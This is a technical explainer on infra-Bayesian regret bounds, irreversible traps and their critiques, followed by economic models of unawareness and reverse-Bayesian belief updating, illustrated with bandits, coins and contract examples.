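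The benchmark rises if the agent's class contains more specific models that are also true. The bound holds for every true model in the class, so a learner with low regret has to match the best guarantee among them. If the agent in the trap bandit had also held the hypothesis that there was no trap, low regret would have required it to earn close to 0.7 per pull in a safe world. It could have tested for a trap by pulling the better arm. Aryal and colleagues' figures fit a trap that springs on 1% of pulls, so 500 pulls without a loss would leave less than a 1% chance that the arm was trapped. In a risky world, an agent that ran this test and stopped at the first loss would give up about 950 on average. That would be ruinous in a run of 100 pulls but worthwhile in a run of a million, where an agent that avoided the better arm of a safe machine would give up 400,000.

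### How fast regret falls

In the favourable cases, total regret grows roughly in proportion to √T. If we set constants aside, this means a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Appel and Kosoy's general bound separates the difficulty of predicting from the difficulty of choosing:

Reg(M, T) ≤ 2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T)

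In every round, the agent forecasts the result of each action. The number β limits the total error of these forecasts, measured by how far they lie outside the true model's credal sets, and α limits the total amount by which they overestimate the reward. Both limits hold with probability 1 − δ. The function dec, a version of the "decision-estimation coefficient" from earlier learning theory, measures how far the agent's reward per round can fall short of what a model guarantees when the agent's actions barely distinguish that model from its current forecast. If dec(ε) is small, the agent can always find actions that either get nearly as much reward as a true model guarantees or produce evidence that its forecast is wrong.

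The separate term for overestimates has no counterpart in the theory for ordinary hypotheses, where an accurate forecast can't stay too optimistic for long. Appel and Kosoy explain why it is needed with the example of an arm that, according to a true model, returns at least 0.7. The arm always returns 0.8, but the agent keeps predicting 0.9. This forecast stays within the set that the model allows, so its error relative to the model is zero, but the agent overestimates the arm every time and may neglect a better one.

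Their forecasting method works like a prediction market. Each model in the class has a bettor, who gains money if the model is true and the market's forecasts fall outside its sets. One further bettor is a pessimist, who gains whenever the market expects more reward than the environment delivers. The algorithm sets the market's odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a bettor could profit reliably, it would end up with more than all the money in the market, so the errors that would allow this must stay small in total. With N models in the class, the method achieves

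β ≤ ln(2N/δ) and α ≤ √T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

For δ = 0.01, β is about 12 with a thousand models and about 19 with a million, so a larger class needs little extra data for forecasting. Choosing well among a million models may still be hard, and dec measures this difficulty. The computation may also be hard.

If dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε, the bound on regret grows as √T. If dec(ε) shrinks as the square root of ε, the bound grows as T^(3/4), and if it shrinks as the cube root, the bound grows as T^(5/6). These rates leave out the regret that forecasting adds. Appel and Kosoy also prove that if dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below a constant times T^q for any q less than 1. The upper and lower bounds don't match, but provided that forecasting is feasible, together they separate the classes that an agent can learn with regret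 bounded by a constant times T^q, for some q less than 1, from those it can't.

The theory applies to robust Markov decision processes. In these problems the world is in one of S states, the agent chooses among A actions, and an adversary picks the distribution of the next state and reward from a set that depends on the current state and action. Each episode lasts H steps, after which the world returns to its starting state. Over T episodes, regret is at most about H√(S³AT), apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). The new bound reduces the amount of data needed, but the algorithm that achieves it isn't computationally efficient, and the result leaves open whether an efficient one could achieve √T regret.

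*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, by Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak, gives a fast algorithm for a simpler class of hypotheses, systems of linear equations relating the chosen arm to the average outcome. There are usually fewer equations than unknowns, so the equations restrict the outcome without determining it. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the learner plays one arm for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside its estimate of what is possible, it enlarges the estimate. It then chooses the arm with the best worst case under the current estimate. If the adversary never uses some of its freedom, the learner may never discover that freedom, but loses nothing as a result.

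This version has regret of about T^(2/3), and a refined one achieves about √T, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The refined version runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The result also needs a geometric condition, that the equations do not nearly graze the edge of the set of possible outcomes, because a small error in estimating them could then change the guaranteed value a great deal. Kosoy and Pathak show that several small generalizations of this class are NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for them is very unlikely to exist.

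### The assumption that remains

These bounds apply only to true models, meaning those consistent with the actual environment. If the class contains no true model, the bounds guarantee nothing, however many rounds the agent plays.

The model that allows every distribution over the listed observations after every action is always true. Adding it to the class ensures that the assumption holds, but it guarantees only the highest worst-case reward available from any action. If each arm of a slot machine can pay nothing, that reward is zero, and even an agent that always pulls the worst arm has no regret relative to it. Any other model trades a stronger guarantee against a greater risk of being false. For example, if an arm's probability of paying sometimes dips to 0.55, a model with a lower bound of 0.6 is false and supports no guarantee, while one with a lower bound of 0.5 is true but guarantees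 only 0.5.

Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption without removing it. The agent no longer needs a hypothesis that describes the world exactly, but it does need one that states a true property of the world, and that property must be useful enough to raise the guaranteed value. In Kosoy and Pathak's framework, the class still contains a true hypothesis, and each hypothesis is a partial specification of the environment. This requirement is easier to meet because a few reliable facts about the furniture could be enough for a household robot, whereas the Bayesian requirement would force someone to write down the behaviour of everyone in the household.

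Another approach in learning theory, called agnostic learning, assumes nothing about the environment. It compares the learner with the best strategy in a fixed list, even if that strategy does badly. For bandits this works if the list is short, but the regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies, and there are impossibility results for infinite lists. In reinforcement learning, the agnostic approach usually needs too much data to be feasible, even with unlimited computing power. Kosoy and Pathak present their framework as an alternative for such cases. The infra-Bayesian learner gets a guarantee where the agnostic one often can't, but that guarantee depends on an assumption about the world.

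The coin with the doubling blocks shows that the form of the hypotheses matters too. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, M(a) is the same set in every round. The coin is certain to land heads on some flips and tails on others, so a model consistent with the coin must include both certainties and, because the set is convex, every probability in between. If each flip is a round, the only such model allows everything, and the agent is guaranteed nothing from betting on the coin. Dividing the flips into episodes doesn't help much, because the blocks keep growing while the episodes stay the same length.

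A hypothesis with some memory does better. From the eighth flip onwards, each block of identical results lasts at least eight flips. An agent that always bets a dollar on a repeat of the last result is then wrong at most once in every eight flips. Even without knowing that the blocks double in length, it is guaranteed a long-run average of at least $0.75 per flip.

The experiments of Aryal and colleagues met the assumption by design. In the test with ranges of payout probabilities, the agent knew the ranges from the start, and in the trap bandit, its hypotheses described every world. For the Bayesian agent that badly underestimated the danger, using Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's current beliefs, lowered median regret in risky worlds only from 609.6 to 595.2.

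The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the trap only because the researchers had included the trap in its hypotheses. If they had given it only safe worlds, no ambiguity would have remained, and it would have behaved exactly like a Bayesian that was certain of safety, at least until a loss of 1,000 gave it an observation outside its model. The experiment compared how the two agents handled a danger that both sets of hypotheses included, so it didn't test how either would handle an unforeseen one.

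### Actions that can't be undone

Having a true hypothesis doesn't guarantee good results if the agent can make an irreversible mistake while it learns. Matolcsi gives an example with two possible environments. In the first, an agent that starts with action 1 goes to Heaven and receives the best possible result in every later round, while one that starts with action 2 goes to Hell and always receives the worst. In the second environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped. If the agent chooses action 1 with probability p, it ends up in Hell with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, and the agent can't leave Hell by learning from later experience.

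In learning theory such an action is called a trap. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some way of acting brings the average regret per round towards zero for every hypothesis in the class as the agent's horizon grows. The class with these two environments isn't learnable for a Bayesian agent. It isn't learnable for an infra-Bayesian agent either, because an ordinary environment is an imprecise hypothesis whose sets have one member each. Matolcsi notes that infra-Bayesianism wasn't meant to solve the problem of traps, but calls the problem a serious limit on any theory of agents in the real world, where death is the most obvious trap.

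Appel and Kosoy's definition of consistency implicitly rules out harmful traps. The environment's response to action a must lie in M(a) after every history, including those in which the agent has made terrible mistakes, so an action that guarantees V(M) is always available. One mistake may permanently reduce what the agent can achieve, but never to less than V(M). If we describe Heaven and Hell in this framework, each action must allow both the best and the worst result, so the guaranteed value falls to the reward in Hell. An agent in Hell then has no regret, but only because the benchmark no longer includes the chance of Heaven.

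Hypotheses with memory need an explicit condition to guarantee that an agent can learn them. Matolcsi describes models in which the world has hidden states, and the current state and action determine a credal set for the next state. According to a theorem he credits to Kosoy, a class of such models is learnable if each has finitely many states and is "communicating". This means that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability one, whatever an adversary chooses from the credal sets, so it can recover from every mistake. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since an agent that only bets on a coin can't do lasting damage even if it has no control over when the coin changes face.

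The trap bandit contains no trap in this sense, despite its name, because an agent that has just lost 1,000 can pull the other arm in the next round with the same prospects as before. The experiment therefore tested caution about large losses that an agent can survive, not irreversible ones.

### How strong the guarantee is

If the agent has a true hypothesis, faces no traps, and plays for a very long time, its total reward has a guaranteed minimum, but it may still act foolishly as long as it earns at least that much. This is the main criticism in Matolcsi's essay, which he wrote during a research fellowship on the theory. He called the guarantees for general environments "pretty weak", though he thought it plausible that the theory was a step towards stronger ones.

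His argument starts with ordinary learners. Such an agent might touch a hot stove every turn as long as its observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, and never touch it again after the first deviation. If all its hypotheses treat the observations as independent random draws, then under each of them the alternation soon breaks by chance, and the agent touches the stove only slightly more than twice on average. Its regret is therefore low under every hypothesis. But if the observations really do keep alternating, which none of the hypotheses describes, the agent touches the stove every turn forever.

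A larger hypothesis class removes this failure but allows others. Matolcsi's next pattern has a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any larger square) and a 0 everywhere else. An ordinary hypothesis with finitely many states assigns almost no probability to a long run of this pattern, so a learner with a class of such hypotheses may have the stove habit for this pattern and still meet its regret bound.

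An infra-Bayesian agent can do better with a hypothesis that captures only part of the pattern. Suppose that each 1 costs the agent 3, each touch of the stove costs 1, and touching the stove has no effect on the observations. One hypothesis allows any sequence. Another requires a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and leaves the rest open. About 61% of all numbers are square-free, and two thirds are divisible by neither 4 nor 9. The average losses per turn are:

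| Hypothesis | Worst case if the agent never touches the stove | Loss if the square-free pattern triggers the habit |
|---|---|---|
| any sequence | 3.00 | 2.82 |
| 0 at every multiple of 4 or 9 | 2.00 | 2.82 |

Under the first hypothesis, the worst case is a 1 at every position. The square-free pattern causes less loss than that even after the burns are added, so the habit doesn't increase the agent's worst-case loss and the regret bound permits it. Under the second hypothesis, the habit raises the worst-case loss from 2.00 to 2.82, so an agent with low regret can't have it. The agent can't describe the square-free pattern exactly, but a rule that explains most of the zeros is enough to rule out the habit. An ordinary hypothesis about the multiples of 4 and 9 would also have to assign definite probabilities to the other positions.

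The protection is still incomplete. If the agent never touched the stove, it would lose 1.82 per turn to the square-free pattern, which is 0.18 less than the second hypothesis guarantees. The regret bound therefore allows the agent to touch the stove on up to about 18% of turns. In general, the bound only requires the agent to do as well as the best guarantee among its true hypotheses, even when it could do better.

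Matolcsi illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns. As long as everything else goes badly, the agent must avoid the stove to meet its bound. But if the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket, and none of its hypotheses accounts for this luck, the bound no longer prevents it from touching the stove.

Kosoy, who appears to have written the replies below the essay, answered that an agent would touch the stove to explore, because an agent that never tests whether touching it might sometimes be useful can't learn. Kosoy added that early chemists may have looked just as foolish to their neighbours. Matolcsi replied that his agent had finished exploring, and that it was odd for the weather to undo what the agent had already learned. Kosoy then conceded that the regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but argued that a natural algorithm would not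 do it. Such an algorithm picks a hypothesis that fits the observations so far and follows the best policy for it, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile.

That is a reasonable expectation about algorithms, but it isn't a theorem. Kosoy proposed a stronger requirement, that the agent's behaviour converge to a policy that remains optimal when the environment contains a little noise, but soon withdrew it. The difficulty is that several imprecise hypotheses can be true at once without any single policy being best for all of them. In Kosoy's example, observation p carries no loss and q a loss of 1, while action a carries no loss and b a loss of 0.1. If the agent knows nothing about the environment, the worst case is an endless run of q. The policy "take a, but take b after seeing p" is then as good as always taking a, because p never occurs in the worst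 case. The noise requirement would exclude this policy. But the policy can be right under a more specific hypothesis, in which b makes p more likely, and that hypothesis may also be true. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough set of hypotheses may have to touch the stove now and then, since it can never be certain that doing so has no hidden benefit.

Another proposal was to give the agent hypotheses that limit how bad the unexplained part of the world can be. For example, a hypothesis could say that the stove always burns and that everything else causes at most a certain average loss per turn. If the agent had many such hypotheses with different limits, good outcomes would be evidence for a lower limit, which would leave the agent less room for avoidable losses. Matolcsi objects that the average has to cover some definite period. A hypothesis that requires a minimum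 number of good observations in every hundred turns fails if good and bad observations come in longer and longer blocks, as with the doubling coin, and so does any hypothesis with a longer fixed period. Averaging over the agent's whole life doesn't work either, because the hypothesis would then change with the agent's lifespan. Allowing such hypotheses would also allow one in which a stove burns for half of the agent's life and then turns things to gold, and the agent could test this only by touching stoves for half its life.

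The advantage over Bayesian learning is also smaller than the motivating examples suggest. Solomonoff induction is a Bayesian method that considers every computable sequence and gives more weight to those that shorter programs produce. Matolcsi cites a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, which implies that this method learns that every second bit is always the same, even if no program could generate the other bits. He adds that nobody knows whether this still holds if every second bit is merely biased. A practical agent can't use the result because Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, but it shows that a Bayesian with no true hypothesis can still learn part of a pattern. This follows directly from the definitions for infra-Bayesian agents, though proving it for Solomonoff induction was difficult.

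The regret bounds from 2024 onwards are stronger than those Matolcsi could assess, since they give learning rates and, in the linear case, a fast algorithm. They don't resolve his objection about the stove, because they still compare the agent's performance with the value its true hypotheses guarantee. He also doubted whether a class of hypotheses could be detailed enough to explain most of what happens and still small enough for an agent to use. Kosoy thought it natural to assume that such a class exists, partly because deep learning shows that simple algorithms can do well in many domains. The NP-hardness results don't refute this, because they concern the hardest cases of particular classes. But Kosoy and Pathak prove fast learning only for a class of linear equations about a slot machine, which is much simpler than a household with people in it.

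## How unawareness theory models what an agent has not conceived

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the result of the next coin flip open, but only between heads and tails. To describe an agent that has never thought that the coin could land on its edge, a modeller has to include that outcome in the model but exclude it from what the agent can conceive, which is hard to do with an ordinary state space.

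### Knowing what one does not know

Let Ω be the set of all states. An event is a set of states, such as those in which it rains. For each state ω, let P(ω) be the set of states the agent considers possible when ω is the true state. In state ω, the agent knows an event E if every state in P(ω) belongs to E. We write K(E) for the set of states in which the agent knows E, and ¬E for the set of states outside E.

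In the usual version, P sorts the states into separate groups, and the agent knows only which group contains the true state. Whenever such an agent doesn't know an event, it knows that it doesn't know. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the counterexample of someone who is having a house built and has never thought about city regulations on driveways. He doesn't know that the regulations forbid the driveway he wants, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he doesn't know this. Because of this problem, several economists had already tried to model unawareness with overlapping possibility sets.

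Dekel and colleagues use a story about Sherlock Holmes's assistant, Watson, to show what goes wrong. A house has a dog that barks at human intruders and a cat that howls at intruding dogs. In state a there is a human intruder, in state b a dog intruder, and in state c no intruder. When Watson hears a bark, he knows the state is a, and when he hears a howl, he knows it is b. In state c he hears nothing. Holmes would infer from the silence that there was no intruder, but Watson doesn't make this inference and still considers all three states possible.

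Watson knows that there is a human intruder only in state a. In b he knows that he doesn't know this, but in c he doesn't, so in c he seems to be unaware of the intruder. The event "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is then {c}. Watson never knows that the state is c, and because he knows whatever is true in every state, he always knows that he doesn't know it. He is therefore aware of {c}. The model thus describes a man who has never thought of a human intruder but has thought of the possibility that he is unaware of one.

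### The impossibility theorem

Dekel and colleagues proved that no rule for deciding when Watson is unaware that meets three conditions can avoid this. Let U(E) be the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E.

| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)) | An agent unaware of an event doesn't know it, and doesn't know that it doesn't know it. |
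| KU introspection | K(U(E)) = ∅ | The agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event. |
| AU introspection | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) | An agent unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it. |

The second condition still lets an agent know that it is unaware of something, as long as it can't say what. The proof needs one more assumption, called necessitation, which says that the agent always knows Ω, the event that is true in every state. This holds automatically when knowledge comes from possibility sets, because P(ω) is always part of Ω. The proof is one line:

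U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Suppose the agent is unaware of an event E. By AU introspection, it is also unaware of U(E), the event that it is unaware of E. By plausibility, it then does not know that it does not know U(E). By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so the agent fails to know U(E) in every state, and the event that it does not know U(E) is all of Ω. The agent therefore does not know Ω. But by necessitation, the agent knows Ω in every state, so it is never unaware of anything.

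Necessitation is the obvious assumption to give up. Without it, the three conditions still imply that an agent fails to know Ω wherever it is unaware of some event. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, concludes that necessitation fails for any agent with real unawareness and therefore can't be used to refute the state-space model. The paper proposes a revised version of the model. Dekel and colleagues had already found a three-state model that violates necessitation and satisfies all three conditions. In one state, the agent knows that the true state is a or c but doesn't know that it is a, b or c.

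To exclude such oddities, they suggested a weaker form of necessitation: if the agent is aware of at least one event, it knows Ω. But this brings back the problem. An agent that is unaware of one event doesn't know Ω, so it is unaware of every event and knows nothing.

The weaker assumption seems hard to deny, since anyone who has rain in mind knows that either it is raining or it isn't. But "it is raining or it isn't" and "the coin is on its edge or it isn't" are both true in every state, so the model treats them as the same event, Ω, and an agent that knows the first must also know the second. Dekel and colleagues trace the theorem to two assumptions behind ordinary state spaces. One is that whether an agent knows a statement depends only on the set of states in which the statement is true. The other is that every statement is either true or false in every state, including the states the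 agent has in mind.

### Listing the sentences an agent has in mind

In 1988, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a model in which an agent can know one sentence but not another that is true in exactly the same states. In each state, the agent has an awareness set, which contains the sentences it is aware of. The agent explicitly knows a sentence if the sentence is in that set and is true in every state the agent considers possible. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) builds on this model. There, the modeller lists only the basic sentences the agent is aware of, and the agent is aware of a longer sentence if it is aware of every basic sentence in it.

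Suppose "the coin lands heads" is on an agent's list and "the coin lands on its edge" isn't. The agent explicitly knows that the coin either lands heads or doesn't, but not that it either lands on its edge or doesn't. Both are equally certain, but the second mentions the edge. The last step of the impossibility proof fails for the same reason. "The agent doesn't know that it is unaware of the edge" may be true in every state, but it also mentions the edge, so the agent doesn't explicitly know it.

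Awareness sets are flexible enough to describe people who reason imperfectly. If the modeller lists sentences one by one, an agent can be aware of a statement without being aware of a longer, logically equivalent one. Their weakness is that the modeller has to supply the list, and the model doesn't explain why some sentences are on it and others aren't.

The method also gives a simple description of awareness of unawareness, the belief that there are possibilities one hasn't conceived. Halpern and Piermont let the available statements differ from state to state and add "shadow propositions", which stand for statements the agent can't formulate. In their example, one agent is aware of a single statement and considers two kinds of state possible, one with only that statement and one that also has a shadow proposition, which a second agent is aware of. The first agent therefore thinks the second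 may have thought of something the first hasn't, but can't say what. Halpern and Piermont mainly study how beliefs change when the agent discovers the missing statement, which the next section covers.

### A lattice of state spaces

Dekel and colleagues thought it most natural to drop the other assumption, that every statement is true or false in every state. A modeller's states should describe the world completely, but the states an agent has in mind should leave out matters it has never thought of. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2005) turned this idea into a general model, which also allows several agents to reason about one another's unawareness. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) sets out the construction in detail. The model replaces the single state space with a lattice, a collection of separate state spaces ordered by how much they can describe.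 Any two spaces in the lattice have a smallest common extension and a largest common part.

Schipper's *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* gives the example of an investor who is thinking of buying a firm. The firm may face a lawsuit and may also come up with an innovation. These two propositions give four spaces with nine states in total.

| What the space can describe | Number of states | "There is a lawsuit" |
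|---|---|---|
| lawsuit and innovation | 4 | true in two, false in two |
| lawsuit only | 2 | true in one, false in one |
| innovation only | 2 | neither true nor false |
| neither | 1 | neither true nor false |

Projections link the spaces by mapping each state to its counterpart in a less expressive space, leaving out whatever that space can't express. For example, the state "lawsuit and innovation" projects to "innovation" in the space that describes only innovation.

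The event "lawsuit" contains the three states in which a lawsuit is true, and its negation contains the three in which it is false. The other three states belong to neither, whereas in an ordinary state space the negation would contain all six states outside the event.

The states that an agent considers possible must all lie in one space, which can be no richer than the space of the true state. The agent is aware of an event if this space can express it. Suppose the true state is one of the four full states, but the investor has never thought of lawsuits and doesn't know whether there will be an innovation. She considers both states in the innovation-only space possible, so she is aware of the innovation and unaware of the lawsuit. In either state, she would consider only these same two possible, so nothing seems to her to be missing.

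Suppose, to apply the impossibility proof to this example, that the investor is unaware of lawsuits in all four full states. The event "she is unaware of lawsuits" then consists of the six states that can express anything about lawsuits. She never knows this event, because the two states she considers possible are not among the six. The proof next negates "she knows that she is unaware of lawsuits". In an ordinary state space the result would be all of Ω, but here it is only those six states. She doesn't know that event either, since it is also about lawsuits. The chain of inclusions therefore ends with the same six states it started with, and there is no contradiction. Necessitation still holds, because the investor knows the event that contains all nine states.

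The lattice model keeps most of the ordinary theory of knowledge. Whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows that it knows it. If the agent is aware of an event but doesn't know it, it knows that it doesn't.

### Possibilities that leave questions open

In the lattice model, an agent is unaware of an event exactly when he doesn't know the event and doesn't know that he doesn't know it. The economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini had earlier used this as a definition of unawareness. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, objects that it misclassifies overconfident people. An investor may believe he knows that a firm is profitable when it is losing money and hiding the losses by fraud. He doesn't know that it is profitable, because it isn't. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he thinks he does. The definition therefore implies that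 he is unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he is thinking about it. The objection is persuasive, and it matters for applications because the overconfidence may come from being unaware of something else, such as that kind of fraud.

Holliday therefore represents awareness separately from knowledge. His model has a single set of possibilities, some more specific than others. In the Watson example there are three. One leaves open whether the dog barks, and the other two are more specific, one in which it barks and one in which it doesn't. An agent is aware of an event if it can divide every possibility it has in mind into a version in which the event happens and a version in which it doesn't. If the dog is silent, Watson has only the open possibility in mind and can't divide it, so he is unaware of the event that the dog barks.

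Holliday escapes the theorem by exempting events that the agent can never know from the second half of plausibility. "Watson is unaware of the barking" is such an event. When the dog barks, the event is false, and when the dog is silent, Watson is unaware of the event, so he never knows it. "Watson doesn't know this event" is then true in every possibility, which makes it the trivial event Ω, and Watson knows Ω. The original condition would require him to be aware of his own unawareness merely because he knows Ω. Holliday compares this to assuming that a student who is thinking of a number must also be thinking of every other number from which one could calculate it. With the exemption, real unawareness is compatible with all the other conditions.

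In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016), Peter Fritz and Harvey Lederman go further and argue that the theorem doesn't rule out unawareness in ordinary state spaces. They distinguish three notions of awareness and see no reason why an ordinary state space couldn't represent two of them. In their model, as Holliday describes it, each state has its own grouping of all the states, and an agent is aware of an event if the event doesn't split any group. They argue that the three conditions need to hold only in certain designated states, and they prove that unawareness is then possible.

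The title of the 1998 paper is therefore too strong. The theorem excludes only a particular combination of conditions, and there are serious arguments against at least one of them. But each of these models has to add something to the ordinary state space, whether a list of sentences, extra spaces, more and less specific possibilities, or a grouping of states. A possibility set and a probability distribution alone don't record which distinctions the agent can draw.

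### Missing distinctions and missing states

Unlike the agent that has never thought of a coin landing on its edge, the investor misses a distinction between states. This kind of unawareness is a coarsening. Her state "innovation" covers both the case with a lawsuit and the case without one. One of her two states will be true whatever happens, and her probability for the innovation may be accurate. But her beliefs don't determine how to divide that probability between the cases with and without a lawsuit, and this gap is one possible source of credal sets.

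An agent who has thought of only heads and tails has a restriction, meaning that a whole state is missing. If the coin lands on its edge, neither of the agent's states is true. Holliday gives a similar example from game theory, in which a player knows that her opponent can move up or down but has never thought of a move to the middle.

The lattice model suits coarsening better than restriction because a projection must give every richer state a counterpart in the poorer space. A space with only heads and tails has no natural counterpart for the coin landing on its edge. The modeller can replace "tails" with "not heads", which covers the edge, but this turns the restriction into a coarsening. It also misdescribes an agent that takes "not heads" to mean tails.

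Holliday makes a similar change in the game. His model contains the game with two moves and a second game with three. The player is aware of the second game only as a vague alternative to the one she knows, and she can't break it down into particular moves. She therefore thinks of the middle move only as part of "some other game". This describes a player well if she allows that she may have misunderstood the rules, but less well if that has never occurred to her.

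### A test based on choices

Schipper distinguishes being unaware of an event from giving it probability zero, using only an agent's choices. An event is null if changing an act's outcome in that event never affects the agent's choices. If an agent gives an event probability zero, the event is null but its negation is not, because the negation has probability one. If an agent is unaware of an event, it ignores both what happens if the event occurs and what happens if it doesn't. Schipper proves that, in the lattice model, an agent is unaware of an event exactly when both the event and its negation are null.

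In his example, a buyer chooses between three contracts for the same firm. Under contract 1, the buyer bears the cost of a possible lawsuit. Under contracts 2 and 3, the seller does, but contract 3 also requires the buyer to pay the seller extra if there is no lawsuit. Suppose, for illustration, that the purchase is otherwise worth $50,000 to the buyer, a lawsuit would cost $100,000 and the extra payment is $10,000. The table gives the resulting payoffs and values in thousands of dollars.

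| Contract | Payoff with a lawsuit | Payoff without a lawsuit | Value to a buyer certain of no lawsuit | Value to a buyer unaware of lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

Both buyers are indifferent between contracts 1 and 2. The buyer who is certain there will be no lawsuit rejects contract 3 because she expects to make the extra payment. The unaware buyer missed the clauses about lawsuits among many pages of legal text, so she sees three identical contracts.

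No probability of the lawsuit can explain her indifference. If a buyer cares only about expected money and gives the lawsuit probability p, the contracts are worth 50 − 100p, 50 and 40 + 10p to her. The first two are equal only if p is 0, and the last two only if p is 1.

The modeller can still represent the unaware buyer with zero probabilities. Schipper merges all the spaces of the lattice into one large set and gives probability zero to every state outside the agent's own space. The lawsuit and its negation then both have probability zero, and all the probability is on states described without reference to lawsuits. This predicts the same choices as the lattice model, but the buyer could not hold these probabilities as beliefs while unaware of lawsuits.

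The test is also hard to carry out because a contract that mentions lawsuits can make its reader aware of them, the same problem as with the ticket on the coin's edge. Schipper accepts that an observer can learn very little about unawareness if people read everything they sign. A full test of the lattice model would compare an agent's choices at different levels of awareness. This would be even harder, because the agent might have to become aware of an event for one choice and unaware of it again for the next. Schipper therefore prefers to interpret the model as a description of what a modeller, or another player, believes the agent would choose.

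The test also depends on the lattice model's assumption that anyone who can conceive of an event can conceive of its negation. This assumption suits an agent who is missing a distinction, but not one who is missing a state. Suppose an agent considers only heads and tails, and chooses between bets only by what they pay in those two cases. The coin landing on its edge is then null, because changing what a bet pays in that case doesn't affect the agent's choices. But its negation, "heads or tails", isn't null, because the agent prefers a ticket that pays a dollar in both cases to one that pays nothing. An agent that had considered the edge and was certain it wouldn't happen would make the same choices. Schipper notes that a model by David Ahn and Haluk Ergin allows an event to be completely unforeseen when its negation is not, and he treats this as a different notion from unawareness.

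## How beliefs change when a new possibility is discovered

The models of unawareness described so far apply to an agent at a single moment. If the agent then sees a coin land on its edge, which it hadn't considered possible, it needs probabilities for a larger state space, and Bayesian updating alone can't provide them. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, working paper 2010, journal version 2013) gives a rule for an agent whose list of possibilities grows.

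### States built from acts and consequences

Savage's theory takes the state space as given. Karni and Vierø construct it from two lists that the agent has in mind, the feasible acts and their possible consequences. A state is a function that assigns one consequence to every feasible act, so it settles what would happen whichever act the agent chose. With m acts and n consequences, there are nᵐ conceivable states. For example, if a patient can take either of two drugs and each can succeed or fail, there are 2² = 4 states:

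| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old drug | success | failure | success | failure |
| New drug | success | success | failure | failure |

If the patient discovers that the drugs can also have a side effect, there are three consequences and 3² = 9 states. The four old states remain, and in each of the five new ones at least one drug has the side effect. If she instead discovers a third drug, there are 2³ = 8 states. Each old state splits in two, because it left open whether the third drug would work. Discovering a consequence therefore corrects a restriction by adding missing states, while discovering an act corrects a coarsening by dividing the existing ones. Karni and Vierø's historical examples include syphilis, which was a new consequence for Europeans after the discovery of the New World. Another is the nuclear chain reaction, which was a new way to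 produce two known consequences, electricity and explosions.

The construction also covers discoveries that link a known act to a known consequence. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. In Karni and Vierø's model, the states in which the bowls spread the disease were already conceivable but had probability zero. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, so this change also needs a new rule. The discovery isn't awareness growth in the strict sense, though, because the set of conceivable states stays the same.

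### Keeping the old proportions

Karni and Vierø assume that the agent maximizes expected utility both before and after a discovery, and they connect its choices at the two times with two further axioms. The first, invariant risk preferences, requires the agent to rank lotteries over the old consequences as it did before. The second, awareness consistency, applies when we extend two bets on the old states so that both give the same outcome in each new state. The agent must then rank the extended bets as it ranked the originals.

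Suppose an agent gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.4, and cares only about expected money. One ticket pays $40 on heads and another pays $60 on tails. Each is worth $24, so the agent is indifferent between them. The agent then discovers that the coin can land on its edge, in which case both tickets pay nothing. Awareness consistency requires the agent to remain indifferent, so 40 × P(heads) must equal 60 × P(tails), which means heads must still be one and a half times as probable as tails.

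The same argument applies to any two old states s and t that had positive probability:

P_new(s) / P_new(t) = P_old(s) / P_old(t)

This rule is called reverse Bayesianism. If the new states receive a total probability of q, the probability of each old state is multiplied by 1 − q. If the edge receives a probability of 0.10, heads falls from 0.6 to 0.54 and tails from 0.4 to 0.36, and both tickets are now worth $21.60. If the agent later learns that the coin can't land on its edge, Bayes' rule divides the two remaining probabilities by 0.9, which restores 0.6 and 0.4.

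When the agent discovers a new act, a similar axiom preserves the old states' relative probabilities in the groups of new states that replace them. Because these groups cover the whole state space, each group has the same probability as the state it replaces. If the patient gave a probability of 0.4 to both drugs succeeding, the probabilities of the two states that replace this one must add up to 0.4, but the axiom doesn't determine how to divide the 0.4 between them. Karni and Vierø contrast their model with Ahn and Ergin's, in which an event's probability can change when a description divides the event into parts.

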